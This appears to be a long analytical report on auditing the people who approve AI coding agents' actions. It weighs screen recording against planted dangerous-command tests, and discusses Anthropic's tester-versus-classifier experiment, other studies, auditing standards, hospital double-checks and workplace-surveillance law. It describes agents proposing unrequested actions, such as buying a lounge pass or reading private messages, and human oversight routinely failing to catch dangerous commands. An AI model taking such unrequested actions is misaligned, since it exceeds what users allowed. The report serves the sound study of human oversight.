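The official British case for cockpit cameras is mainly about accidents. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 762* (2006) concluded that image recorders could provide useful extra information in certain accident scenarios, if properly installed and analysed. After a police helicopter accident in 2013, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 3/2015* (2015) recommended that new police helicopters carry recorders that capture at least the last two hours of crew speech and cockpit images. Images can clearly help investigators explain a crash, but that is little evidence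 for the value of filming normal flights.

A closer parallel is Gallagher's *Cockpit Observation Programme for Helicopter Operations* (2025), an article by an aviation consultant on an insurance company's website. It proposes cameras for LOSA because most helicopters have no spare cockpit seat. On an eight-passenger helicopter, an observer also takes up an eighth of the paying load. With a camera, the observer can pause, rewind and zoom in on a switch to see whether the crew moved it. Even when an observer does fly, the recording can settle doubts afterwards. The claims are sensible, but Gallagher reports no results from flights reviewed this way.

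### What else the camera sees

A recording of a reviewer's screen will also capture things unrelated to approvals, which may include a password in a configuration file or a colleague's message about her divorce. It may also capture customers' names and addresses if the reviewer opens a table of them to check a command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of developers worked on projects with confidential code and 49% on projects with sensitive data. Many of them could hardly record an ordinary day without capturing some of that code or data.

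Even where the law lets an employer record screens, a reviewer can't consent for the other people whose information appears on them. The Copenhagen hospital obtained written consent from both staff and patients, and staff switched the recorder off if anyone refused. A developer can't ask every customer whose record appears in a database table. Employers also worry about exposing their own secrets. For *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026), researchers observed developers over video calls. One participant allowed only sound recording because of intellectual property concerns. Some companies kept ownership of the recordings and gave the researchers access.

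Redaction (removing sensitive material from a recording) works best on the reviewer's own computer, before the video leaves it. The simplest way is to capture only the windows needed for the work and leave out email, chat and the password manager. Software can also search for text that looks like a password or a card number and black it out, but it will miss some. Anyone who can pause the video can read a password that was on the screen for a fraction of a second, so if a password gets through, the team should change it.

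Redaction can also remove the evidence. In the database migration case, a recorder that left out the chat window would have hidden the colleague's interruption. A better recorder would blank the message but keep the window's name and the time spent there, such as "chat, 50 seconds". That doesn't help when the reviewer was checking the sensitive material itself. If he opened a customer's record to see whether the agent was about to delete the right one, an auditor who sees only a grey rectangle can't tell whether he opened the right record.

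Deleting recordings early limits the damage from a leak. A team might delete each video as soon as two people have coded it, or after 30 days at the latest, and keep only the coded timeline. If a bad approval comes to light three months later, nobody can watch the recording. That's acceptable if the purpose is to learn how people usually check actions. A company that wants recordings for investigating incidents would need to keep them longer, and would have a harder time persuading reviewers that the recordings weren't for assigning blame.

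Recording can also be temporary. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, researchers first labelled screen recordings by hand and then repeated the set-up with an automatic logging tool. A team could similarly record for two weeks to find out which acts, such as opening the full command or a test result, usually go with a real check. It could then switch the recorder off and log only those acts.

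Recording only around approvals would do the most to reduce the amount of video kept. The software would hold the latest minute of video in memory and keep overwriting it. When an approval request appeared, the software would save that minute and keep recording until two minutes after the decision. If a reviewer had 20 separate requests in an eight-hour day and took a minute over each, the company would keep 80 minutes of video, a sixth of the day. The two minutes after each decision would capture many of the late checks that Mozannar and colleagues found.

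A clip that starts a minute before the request may miss earlier checks, because a reviewer may have opened the relevant file or test result long before the agent asked for approval. A short clip can therefore show that she made a check, but not that she failed to make one. The developer who had gone through the branches with her team that morning would seem to have approved the request without checking in any clip that began after lunch.

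## The case for testing what reviewers catch

A recording can miss a reviewer's checks, but the log contains her answers. Since she is there to stop bad actions, an employer could measure how many she refuses instead of observing how she works. It hardly matters whether she reads every line or glances at the screen and relies on twenty years' experience, as long as she refuses the dangerous deletions. Opening every file and scrolling through every script is no use if she still approves a dangerous deletion.

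Bad requests are rare, which makes it hard to observe how reviewers handle them. A reviewer who gets 20 requests a day, one in 200 of them bad, sees a bad one about every ten working days. A tester can instead plant harmless requests that look dangerous, and can give the same test to a thousand people without recording anyone's screen.

### Anthropic's experiment

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic ran a test of this kind. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

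The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both the tester and the classifier stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
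|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed, refusing 6 of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%). The shortfall suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Blocking every command that either objected to would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

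Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The most obvious explanation is fatigue or habit, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The 5% rate is not far above the 3% of ordinary requests that Claude Code's users refuse. These figures come from different people, but late in a session the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones.

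Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain a change to it. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in the same experiment. The comparison is incomplete without that number, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The setting was also artificial. The testers had no code of their own to lose and no customers to harm, and someone who knows she is working in a test environment might reasonably approve whatever the agent proposes. People who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, but on balance the setting probably made the testers less careful than working developers. Even if developers refuse three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

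Anthropic also looked at real work, using a model to grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was serious enough to affect a live system, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comes closest to measuring what an employer cares about, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

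### Higher scores in other experiments

Other experiments have produced much higher refusal rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people from outside the software industry an imaginary assistant to supervise for a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

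| How participants gave permission | People | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| Answered only when a model referred an action to them | 44 | 53.9% |
| Wrote standing rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 35 | 39.6% (97 of 245) |

The people who judged every action let through 94.1% of the required ones, so they weren't just refusing everything.

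The 53.9% for automated review is not directly comparable to the 89% for Anthropic's classifier, which blocks actions itself. Yan's model flagged all seven unrequested actions but left the decision to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

The standing rules had a similar weakness. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. In 56 cases, the unrequested action was of a kind the participant had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those the participant approved it. Participants felt firmly in control under all three systems, so a survey would not have revealed the difference.

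The exercise took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. The scores also depend on the answer key. Among people who judged every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted the call as a failure because nobody had requested it, but many travellers would find it helpful. Excluding the call raises the refusal rate from 59.6% to 67.6%.

A cautious agent can make its supervisor look good. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied websites designed to manipulate their users, for example with a consent box ticked in advance. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight more on a recorded video of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. By the study's own figures, overseers avoided the manipulation more often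 than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The text claims an improvement in 14, which is true only if ties count.)

Much of the overseers' success was due to Operator itself. In an earlier phase without a supervisor, it had avoided the manipulation in eleven tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The overseers' avoidance rates ranged from 91% to 100% in those eleven tasks, but from 25% to 82% in the five where Operator had left the decision to a person and that person's approval therefore mattered. Each rate is based on only about eleven people, but the gap is large.

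A browser game for developers has produced far more data, but of lower quality. Players approve or deny an agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 plays and reports that the average player missed a third of the dangerous commands. Each round lasts one minute, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, and the game tells players to look for danger. About 34% of the game's commands are dangerous, whereas hardly any are at work. The game's developer says it is not an academic study.

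Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that the company called clearly dangerous. The commands were different, but much of the gap is probably because the players expected danger.

The game also shows why a tester should count false alarms. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some of them did so by blocking every command. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

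### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have long faced the same problem. A manager signs to show that she has reviewed the accounts, and the auditor has to find out whether the review would catch a mistake. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, ranks the ways of finding out. In order of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* lists:

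1. inquiry, which means asking people what they do;
2. observation, or watching them do it;
3. inspection of relevant documents;
4. re-performance, in which the auditor does the work again independently.

Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, inquiry alone cannot justify a conclusion that a control (a procedure for preventing or catching errors) is effective. Observation also has limits under the standard, because it covers only the moment when the auditor is watching, and people may work differently when watched.

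Checking for a signature is a form of inspection, but the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that it provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. A click on "approve" is the same kind of sign-off. The alert adds that auditors can't conclude a control works just because they find no errors in the accounts. Similarly, a year without an accident doesn't show that reviewers scrutinise their agents' actions.

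The alert gives an example of a better test. In a company with four branches, each branch's financial controller compares the month's expenses with last year's and with the forecast, then investigates any large differences. The auditor repeats the analysis with the same information and checks whether she picks out the same differences. She also sits in on some of the meetings where the controllers explain their findings to the chief financial officer, or reads summaries of them. The example combines the strongest method in the ranking, repeating the work, with one of the weakest, observing it.

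Supporters of planted tests can cite the low rank of observation, but a planted test isn't re-performance, which repeats decisions about real transactions. A company could re-perform approvals without deceiving anyone by giving an expert, say, 200 past requests from the log, with the information the reviewer had, and comparing their decisions. But if only two of the 200 were bad, a reviewer who had approved everything without looking would agree with the expert 99% of the time. Re-performance works better for the branch accounts because the controller lists the differences and explains each one, while an approval records only a click. Planted tests supply more bad requests, though auditors' standards don't say how much weight to give these tests.

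### Why a reviewer misses a test

Supporters of observation reply that a missed test doesn't show why the reviewer missed it. Suppose three reviewers approve the same planted deletion. Ana didn't read the request. Ben read it but didn't know what one of the options did. Carla understood it but assumed the files were disposable copies. Ana may need fewer requests, Ben a plain-language explanation, and Carla a label showing which files are live. The company can't use a score of zero out of three to choose between these remedies.

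Carla may even have been right to approve. Salerno and colleagues found that people also oversee agents by setting limits before work starts and by reviewing the result. If she had confined the agent to a copy of the files, a deletion that looked frightening would have been harmless.

Passing a test can be just as hard to interpret. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people avoided more manipulation when overseeing an agent than when working alone, but they apparently noticed slightly less of it. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, overseers answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without recognising the manipulation on the page. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen.

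Someone who stops the agent only when it surprises her will probably approve a bad action that looks routine, and a test made up of surprising actions would not reveal this weakness. A supporter of testing might reasonably not mind this in those 16 tasks, since the overseers avoided the harm.

Planted tests also require deception. An employer who tricks staff without warning may lose their trust, and a reviewer who knows that some harmful requests are fake has an excuse for approving a real one. It's fairer to tell everyone that there will be tests but not when, although the warning may make people more careful than usual. The tester should reveal each test as soon as the reviewer has answered. Otherwise, a reviewer who catches the test could spend hours investigating an attack that never happened.

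The remaining objection is that a tester can plant only the dangers she has thought of. Which of those she chooses also greatly affects the results. In Yan's study, the people who judged every action refused the airport call 12% of the time and a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, so they would look much more careful in a test built from similar posts than in one built from phone calls. Real incidents are a better source of tests than a tester's imagination. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that people can't predict them.

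This kind of test can't cover some dangers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on designing approval requests, cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system executes. A tester who changes only the text of a request can't find out whether the reviewer would notice the difference. An observer may see problems that nobody planned for, such as a reviewer with two similar windows open who approves a request in the wrong one.

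### Using each method to check the other

A company could plant tests in the review sessions it records. For example, it could mix 200 dangerous-looking requests in with the real ones. Observers who don't know which requests are planted would then watch the recordings and note whether the reviewer opened the full command before answering.

| | Refused | Approved | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
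| Opened the full command | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| Did not open it | 12 | 108 | 10% |

These results would support keeping "opened the full command" on the observation form, because reviewers who did it caught six times the share of planted requests as those who didn't. If both rates had been 30%, the observers would have been recording a habit unrelated to catching them. The table wouldn't prove that opening the command helps, since careful people may both open commands and catch dangers for other reasons. To test this, the team could show the full command automatically on a random half of the requests and compare the refusal rates.

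The recordings would be most useful where the two methods disagree. In 32 cases, reviewers looked at the full command and still approved it. Some of those approvals may have followed two seconds of scrolling, and others a long search that reached the wrong conclusion. In 12 other cases, reviewers refused without opening the command, and they may have recognised the danger at a glance. But if reviewers who don't open the command also refuse 10% of harmless requests, those 12 refusals are no evidence that they recognised anything.

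A recording can also expose a faulty test. A reviewer might look up the files named in a planted deletion request, find that they don't exist, and approve the request because it can do no damage. Her approval would count as a miss even though she had checked carefully. Another reviewer might mutter "that's one of the tests" and refuse, which would count as a catch.

The test itself can supply some of the missing explanation. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the DEF CON security conference, proposes that the person type a plain-language prediction of what the agent is about to do before approving it. The tester compares the prediction with what the action does, and counts false alarms on clean requests as well as catches. If Ben typed a wrong prediction and approved, he had failed to work out the effect. If Carla predicted the deletion correctly and approved it, the tester would know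 to ask her why she thought it was acceptable. The poster gives no results. Typing a prediction would also make people think harder than usual, so their scores might overstate how well they ordinarily review.

When two sources of evidence conflict, the PCAOB requires auditors to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict. Suppose observers rate a team as careful, but the team approves most of the planted requests. The observers' form might list checks that don't catch anything, the planted requests might look fake, or the team might be careful only when observed. Planting the same requests in observed and unobserved sessions would help the company tell which explanation is right.

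## The case against watching reviewers at work

A recording of a reviewer's screen shows how she checks requests, but also how fast she works, when she takes breaks and what she reads in between. Critics of workplace monitoring object mainly to what an employer could do with the additional information. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist who reviewed patients' histories and blood tests and often worked through interpreters. Her managers tracked the number and length of her appointments, then told her to spend less time with patients.

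Something similar could happen to people who approve agents' actions. The developer who looked up the invoice package before approving it took 65 seconds. A safety team would want more checks like this, but a manager who wants features finished sooner might see a minute in which the agent did nothing.

The fear is that observation begun for safety will become a way to control workers. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or predict what they will do. Britain's Trades Union Congress wants employers to have a legal duty to consult unions before they introduce AI at work. The purpose of observation can change even when an employer starts in good faith. A French property company installed cameras to prevent theft, but supervisors could also watch their staff live on a phone app, according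 to a legal summary on Mondaq.

### Is the queue at fault?

Critics also say that watching reviewers blames them for a badly designed queue of requests. Suppose a reviewer receives *n* requests a day, each takes *s* minutes to scrutinise, and the employer allows *T* minutes for the job. Then

share she can scrutinise ≤ *T* / (*n* × *s*)

A reviewer who has 40 minutes for 120 requests, each of which takes a minute to check properly, can properly check at most 40 of them. An observer would see her rush or skip the other 80 and might conclude that she was careless. Her manager could have calculated that she didn't have enough time without observing her.

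Too many requests is only one possible fault in an approval process. Requests may also interrupt other work, or describe a command but not its effect. If nearly every request is safe, reviewers learn that approving is almost always right. An employer can fix some of these problems by removing routine requests, as Anthropic did, or by putting the evidence a reviewer needs next to the approval button.

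But long queues can't explain all the bad approvals. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and people in Yan's simulation let many unrequested actions through even though they had only 18 to judge. Shorter queues would probably help, but reviewers would still miss some bad actions.

The wording and layout of requests could still be the cause, and an employer can investigate those without watching anyone's real work. It could pay volunteers to review an agent's actions on an invented project and compare several versions of the requests. This is probably the critics' best alternative, but it would miss problems specific to a particular office, such as a test result that appears on a page nobody has open.

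If a company does send observers, their form should cover the reviewer's working conditions as well as the reviewer's actions. It should record how many requests came in the past hour, how much time the employer allows and what else the reviewer was doing. LOSA observers record threats outside the crew's control for much the same reason.

### Performance, stress and rule-breaking

Research on electronic monitoring gives the critics some support, though the average effects are small. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 results from 70 separate samples. They found these average correlations with monitoring, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

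| Outcome | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberate slowness | 0.09 |

To see how small 0.11 is, suppose an employer monitors half its staff and stress follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. A randomly chosen monitored person would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

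*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had better attitudes where organisations monitored more openly and less invasively. Their 2022 version, which covered 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found more stress whatever form the monitoring took. The two analyses presumably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

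Monitoring can also help in some workplaces and hurt in others, even if its average effect is zero. *The Invisible Eye*, a pair of field studies that included call centres, found that more frequent electronic assessments were associated with better call quality. But *Transparency paradox*, Bernstein's study at a Chinese factory, found that workers hid what they were doing from the people watching them. When he hung curtains around some production lines to give workers a little more privacy, their performance rose. He argues that privacy also gave workers room to try out improvements.

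Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and his colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that the monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. Employers may monitor more where people already break rules, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. Thiel told Brink News that this happens because monitored people lose their sense of agency and feel less responsible for what they do. The effect was weaker when people felt their employer treated them fairly.

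If that carries over to approvals, a recorded reviewer might start to feel that catching bad commands is the auditor's job. But nobody in these studies was approving an agent's actions, and "performance" often meant something like handling calls, which is weak evidence about noticing a dangerous deletion. The lack of a performance benefit also matters less here, because a company observes approvals to find out how people check, and it can learn that even if nobody works better as a result.

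### What data protection law would require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to screen recordings, approval logs and planted-test results if reviewers can be identified from them, so an employer can't avoid the law by testing reviewers instead of recording them.

Employers usually justify monitoring by their "legitimate interests". They must then show that the monitoring is necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work, and that the interest outweighs the intrusion. Whether recording reviewers is necessary depends on what the company wants to know. A count of clicks without names would show how often reviewers open the full command, so recording everyone's screen for that purpose would be hard to defend. A recording is easier to justify if the company wants to know what reviewers do between opening a command and approving it.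 If the risk to workers is likely to be high, the employer must also write an impact assessment before the monitoring starts.

In December 2024 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined the property company with the cameras €40,000. The company had also installed tracking software on its employees' computers. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) explains that the software took a screenshot every 3 to 15 minutes and logged a person as inactive after a similar period without typing or moving the mouse. Employees who didn't make up the "inactive" time could lose pay. This software would have logged a reviewer as inactive while they read a long script without touching the keyboard or mouse, so reviewers who read more carefully might have lost more pay.

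Botchorichvili's *France*, a lawyer's article on the case, explains that working from home did not justify permanent surveillance. The company had also failed to inform its staff properly, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. Several people shared one administrator account, which made it impossible to know who had looked at the data. An approval programme could easily avoid that last fault by giving each auditor a separate login and keeping a record of every clip they open.

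French law still allows some monitoring. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that in December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut a fine against Amazon's warehouse business from €32 million to €15 million. The court accepted an indicator that flags two scans of stored items less than 1.25 seconds apart, because it was meant to find possible mistakes and did not force anyone to work at a certain speed. A log that flags approvals given within a second of a long command appearing would be similar, and probably easier to defend than video.

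Amazon still broke the law by keeping all its indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed each of them for that long. A company that deletes recordings after 30 days would also need to justify the 30 days, and calling the programme "training" wouldn't be enough. The original decision, summarised in *Employee monitoring* by the EDPB (the board of Europe's data protection regulators), held that assessing and training staff did not require every detail from the past month.

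Secret recording is even harder to justify. According to the EDPB's *Hidden cameras*, the CNIL fined a Paris department store €100,000 for concealing cameras in its stockrooms and said that employers may hide cameras only in exceptional circumstances. An employer who hides the recorder so that reviewers will behave more naturally is unlikely to meet that standard.

In October 2023 guidance on the UK's version of the GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to choose the least intrusive method that works, explain it to staff and assess the impact of high-risk monitoring before starting it. It warns that people expect more privacy at home, and that consent is usually a poor legal basis because workers depend on their employer and seldom feel free to refuse.

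In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. German courts apply the rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it can cover an approval log as well as a screen recorder. The rule doesn't cover an observer who takes notes on paper, but a form that rates people might need the council's approval under a separate rule on assessment criteria.

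### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives companies a reason to care about scrutiny and also limits how they may measure it. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it and stop the system. An ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk, but an agent that sorts job applications would be. Article 14 doesn't tell employers to watch the overseers, but a company that has never checked whether they read anything may struggle to argue that its oversight is effective.

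Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If a company used AI to score recordings of its reviewers, the scoring system would probably be high-risk and need human oversight too. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

An auditor might want a webcam or eye tracker to show whether a reviewer was paying attention. Whether the ban covers this depends on what the software infers. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, discuss two similar cases in education. They allow software that tracks where a student's eyes point during an online exam, because it infers no emotion. They treat using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited. Applied to reviewers, the rules probably work out like this:

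| Method | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A person watches the recording and fills in a form | Outside the rules on AI systems |
| AI scores how well each reviewer checks requests | High-risk |
| An AI eye tracker records whether the reviewer's gaze reached the command | Not banned, but high-risk if the company uses it to evaluate reviewers |
| AI infers boredom or stress from the reviewer's face | Banned, unless a medical or safety exception applies |
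| AI produces an "attention score" from the reviewer's face | Uncertain, and probably banned if it relies on signs of emotion |

The Commission reads the safety exception as covering only the protection of life and health, so a company that reviews dangerous commands probably could not rely on it when the aim is to prevent the loss of a database.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for Annex III systems, including Article 14, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

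### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on monitoring workers, and Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026) calls the state rules a "patchwork". Recording sound is particularly risky because about a dozen states require everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording, and Illinois requires written consent before a company captures a voiceprint. Recording reviewers as they think aloud could therefore raise more legal problems than recording their screens without sound, particularly if a colleague joins in.

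In August 2026 a federal court in California let wiretapping claims proceed against Otter.ai, whose AI tool joins meetings and takes notes. The plaintiffs say the tool sends audio to the company's servers and the company trains AI on it. A programme that sent reviewers' voices to an outside transcription service might face similar claims.

California has gone further than most states. National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* (2026) describes four laws on AI at work that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. From January 2027, employers there may not use AI monitoring that infers employees' emotions. From July 2027, they may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the output of an automated tool. If they rely primarily on such a tool, a person must corroborate its output against the underlying data or another source. According to the article,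 a manager who just reads a score on a dashboard and signs off has not corroborated it. So an employer who wanted to punish a reviewer primarily because software flagged him for approving actions without checking them would need someone to verify that finding first.

### When a recording can train an AI

Teaching AI agents how people use computers now gives employers another reason to record screens. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for this purpose, and promised not to use the data for anything else (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*).

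Meta employees could not at first opt out of a programme that tracked them to collect data for training AI, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI But It Didn't*. They worried about passwords, immigration documents and card details. A senior executive assured staff that the data was "tightly controlled". In June, Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month, an engineer found that people across the company could open the data, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours. It called this a suspension and said taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, writes that it was still suspended two months later.

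Meta wasn't auditing approvals, but its programme shows how little a promise about how data will be used protects people if the data leaks. It also shows why consent depends on whether recordings will be used for training. Recordings of approvals would be unusually useful for this, because each clip contains a request, any checks the reviewer made and a decision. A company could use thousands of them to build a classifier that approves actions in the reviewer's place. If reviewers had made many of those decisions without proper checks, the classifier might learn to approve actions that should be refused. Someone who agrees to two weeks of recording so that colleagues can improve the prompt has not agreed to help automate her job. In a commentary on the programme, RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, notes that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in the same week that the story broke.

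Consent to training is also harder to take back. An employer can delete a video when a reviewer changes her mind, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. Training also works better with more recordings, while auditors can use a small sample and delete the rest. A company that wants both will be tempted to record more and keep it longer than the audit needs. It should rule out training in the programme's written terms, and ask for separate consent if it later wants to train on the recordings. A reviewer should be able to refuse that request and still take part in the audit.

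### Brief, sampled observation with consent

Supporters of observation reply that most of these complaints concern software that runs all day. The French company's system would have taken between 28 and 140 screenshots of each person in a seven-hour day. When a colleague instead sits beside a volunteer and takes notes for two hours once a year, the volunteer doesn't lose pay for pausing, and there is no stored video to leak or train on.

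The research partly supports this reply. Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive, and feeling fairly treated reduced cheating in Thiel's experiment. Some earlier studies found that monitoring went with higher well-being and job satisfaction when employers used it to help people improve. But the 2022 analysis found extra stress across every kind of monitoring it compared, so a gentler programme may be more popular without being less stressful. None of these studies tested having an observer with a notebook present for two hours a year, which might be too little to have any effect, good or bad.

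Describing video review as "sampled" can mislead people about how much is recorded. If an auditor picks 15 of last month's 60 approvals to watch, all 60 must have been recorded. She watches only a few minutes, but the employer stores all the footage. Keeping only the minutes around each approval reduces the amount stored. A company could also choose days at random in advance, tell the reviewers which ones, and record only then, though reviewers might be more careful on those days.

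Asking for consent protects office reviewers less than it seems to. An airline has plenty of other crews to observe if one declines, but in a team of five reviewers everyone will know who said no, including the manager, who may also decide on promotions. Removing names doesn't help much if only one of the five approves database changes, because the work itself identifies that person. An employer could have an outside body recruit the volunteers and give managers only the combined results from several teams. A company with one small team can't combine results this way, so its reviewers would have to rely on a promise not to punish them.

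Even a short programme can leave recording software on every computer, where a manager can easily switch it on later to investigate a missed deadline. The company should uninstall the software when the study ends, and require a new impact assessment and new consent before anyone reinstalls it.

These weaknesses count far more against video than against a visiting observer. They are also a reason to start by calculating whether reviewers have enough time, then fix the obvious faults in the queue, then use counts without names, and watch people only if an important question remains. But ruling out observation entirely is also risky, because if a redesigned queue still lets dangerous commands through and nobody can tell why, customers who had no say in the arrangement may be harmed.

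## Whether observers find what logs and surveys miss

Watching reviewers is necessary only if approval logs and surveys give an inaccurate or incomplete picture of how they check. Hospitals are a good place to test this because they require staff to make and record certain checks, and researchers have watched staff in wards and operating rooms to see what they did.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the doctor's order, works out the dose and inspects the syringe without being told anything by the first. In a primed check, the first nurse gives away part of the answer, perhaps by saying "That's 4 millilitres of paracetamol, isn't it?", which makes the second nurse more likely to see 4 millilitres. Both kinds of check can end with the same two signatures, so the signatures alone don't show which kind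 took place.

### Watching 5,140 doses

In 2016 a team led by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The seven observers, all trained as nurses or pharmacists, practised for eight weeks before the study began. Over 22 weeks they shadowed nurses picked at random and used a handheld device to record each dose and how the nurses had checked it. They couldn't see the patients' medication charts. An observer who knew that a dose was wrong might have judged the check more harshly. Later a reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose compared the observers' notes with the chart to find errors.

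Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the 5,140 doses.

| What the observers saw | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The team didn't report how many of these doses had two signatures. But two nurses completed a check for 93.5% of them, so a count of signatures would probably have suggested that nearly everyone was following the policy. Logged times wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check that the observers timed, which would look like careful work.

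But the 1% is only the share of checks in which the observers saw no priming at all. They called a check primed if the first nurse gave a hint at any step, so a nurse who heard the drug's name but calculated the dose herself was counted with one who glanced at the syringe and nodded. Many of the primed checks may therefore have involved real thought.

The primed checks may have reduced errors somewhat or not at all. About 40% of the double-checked doses had at least one error, compared with 42% of those with an incomplete check or none. Most errors were minor, and departures from hospital policy counted as errors. After adjusting for differences between the patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers estimated that double-checking lowered the odds of an error by 11%, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to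 test whether the policy would have worked if nurses had followed it.

Policy let one nurse give the other 1,577 doses alone, but nurses asked for a second check on 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Only seven of those checks were independent, so the observers were recording much the same behaviour whether checks were required or voluntary, yet only voluntary checks were associated with fewer errors. Inexperienced nurses asked for checks more often, perhaps because they were unsure. Nurses who weren't multitasking also asked more often, and though the researchers adjusted for that, they can't have adjusted for everything that makes a nurse careful on a given day.

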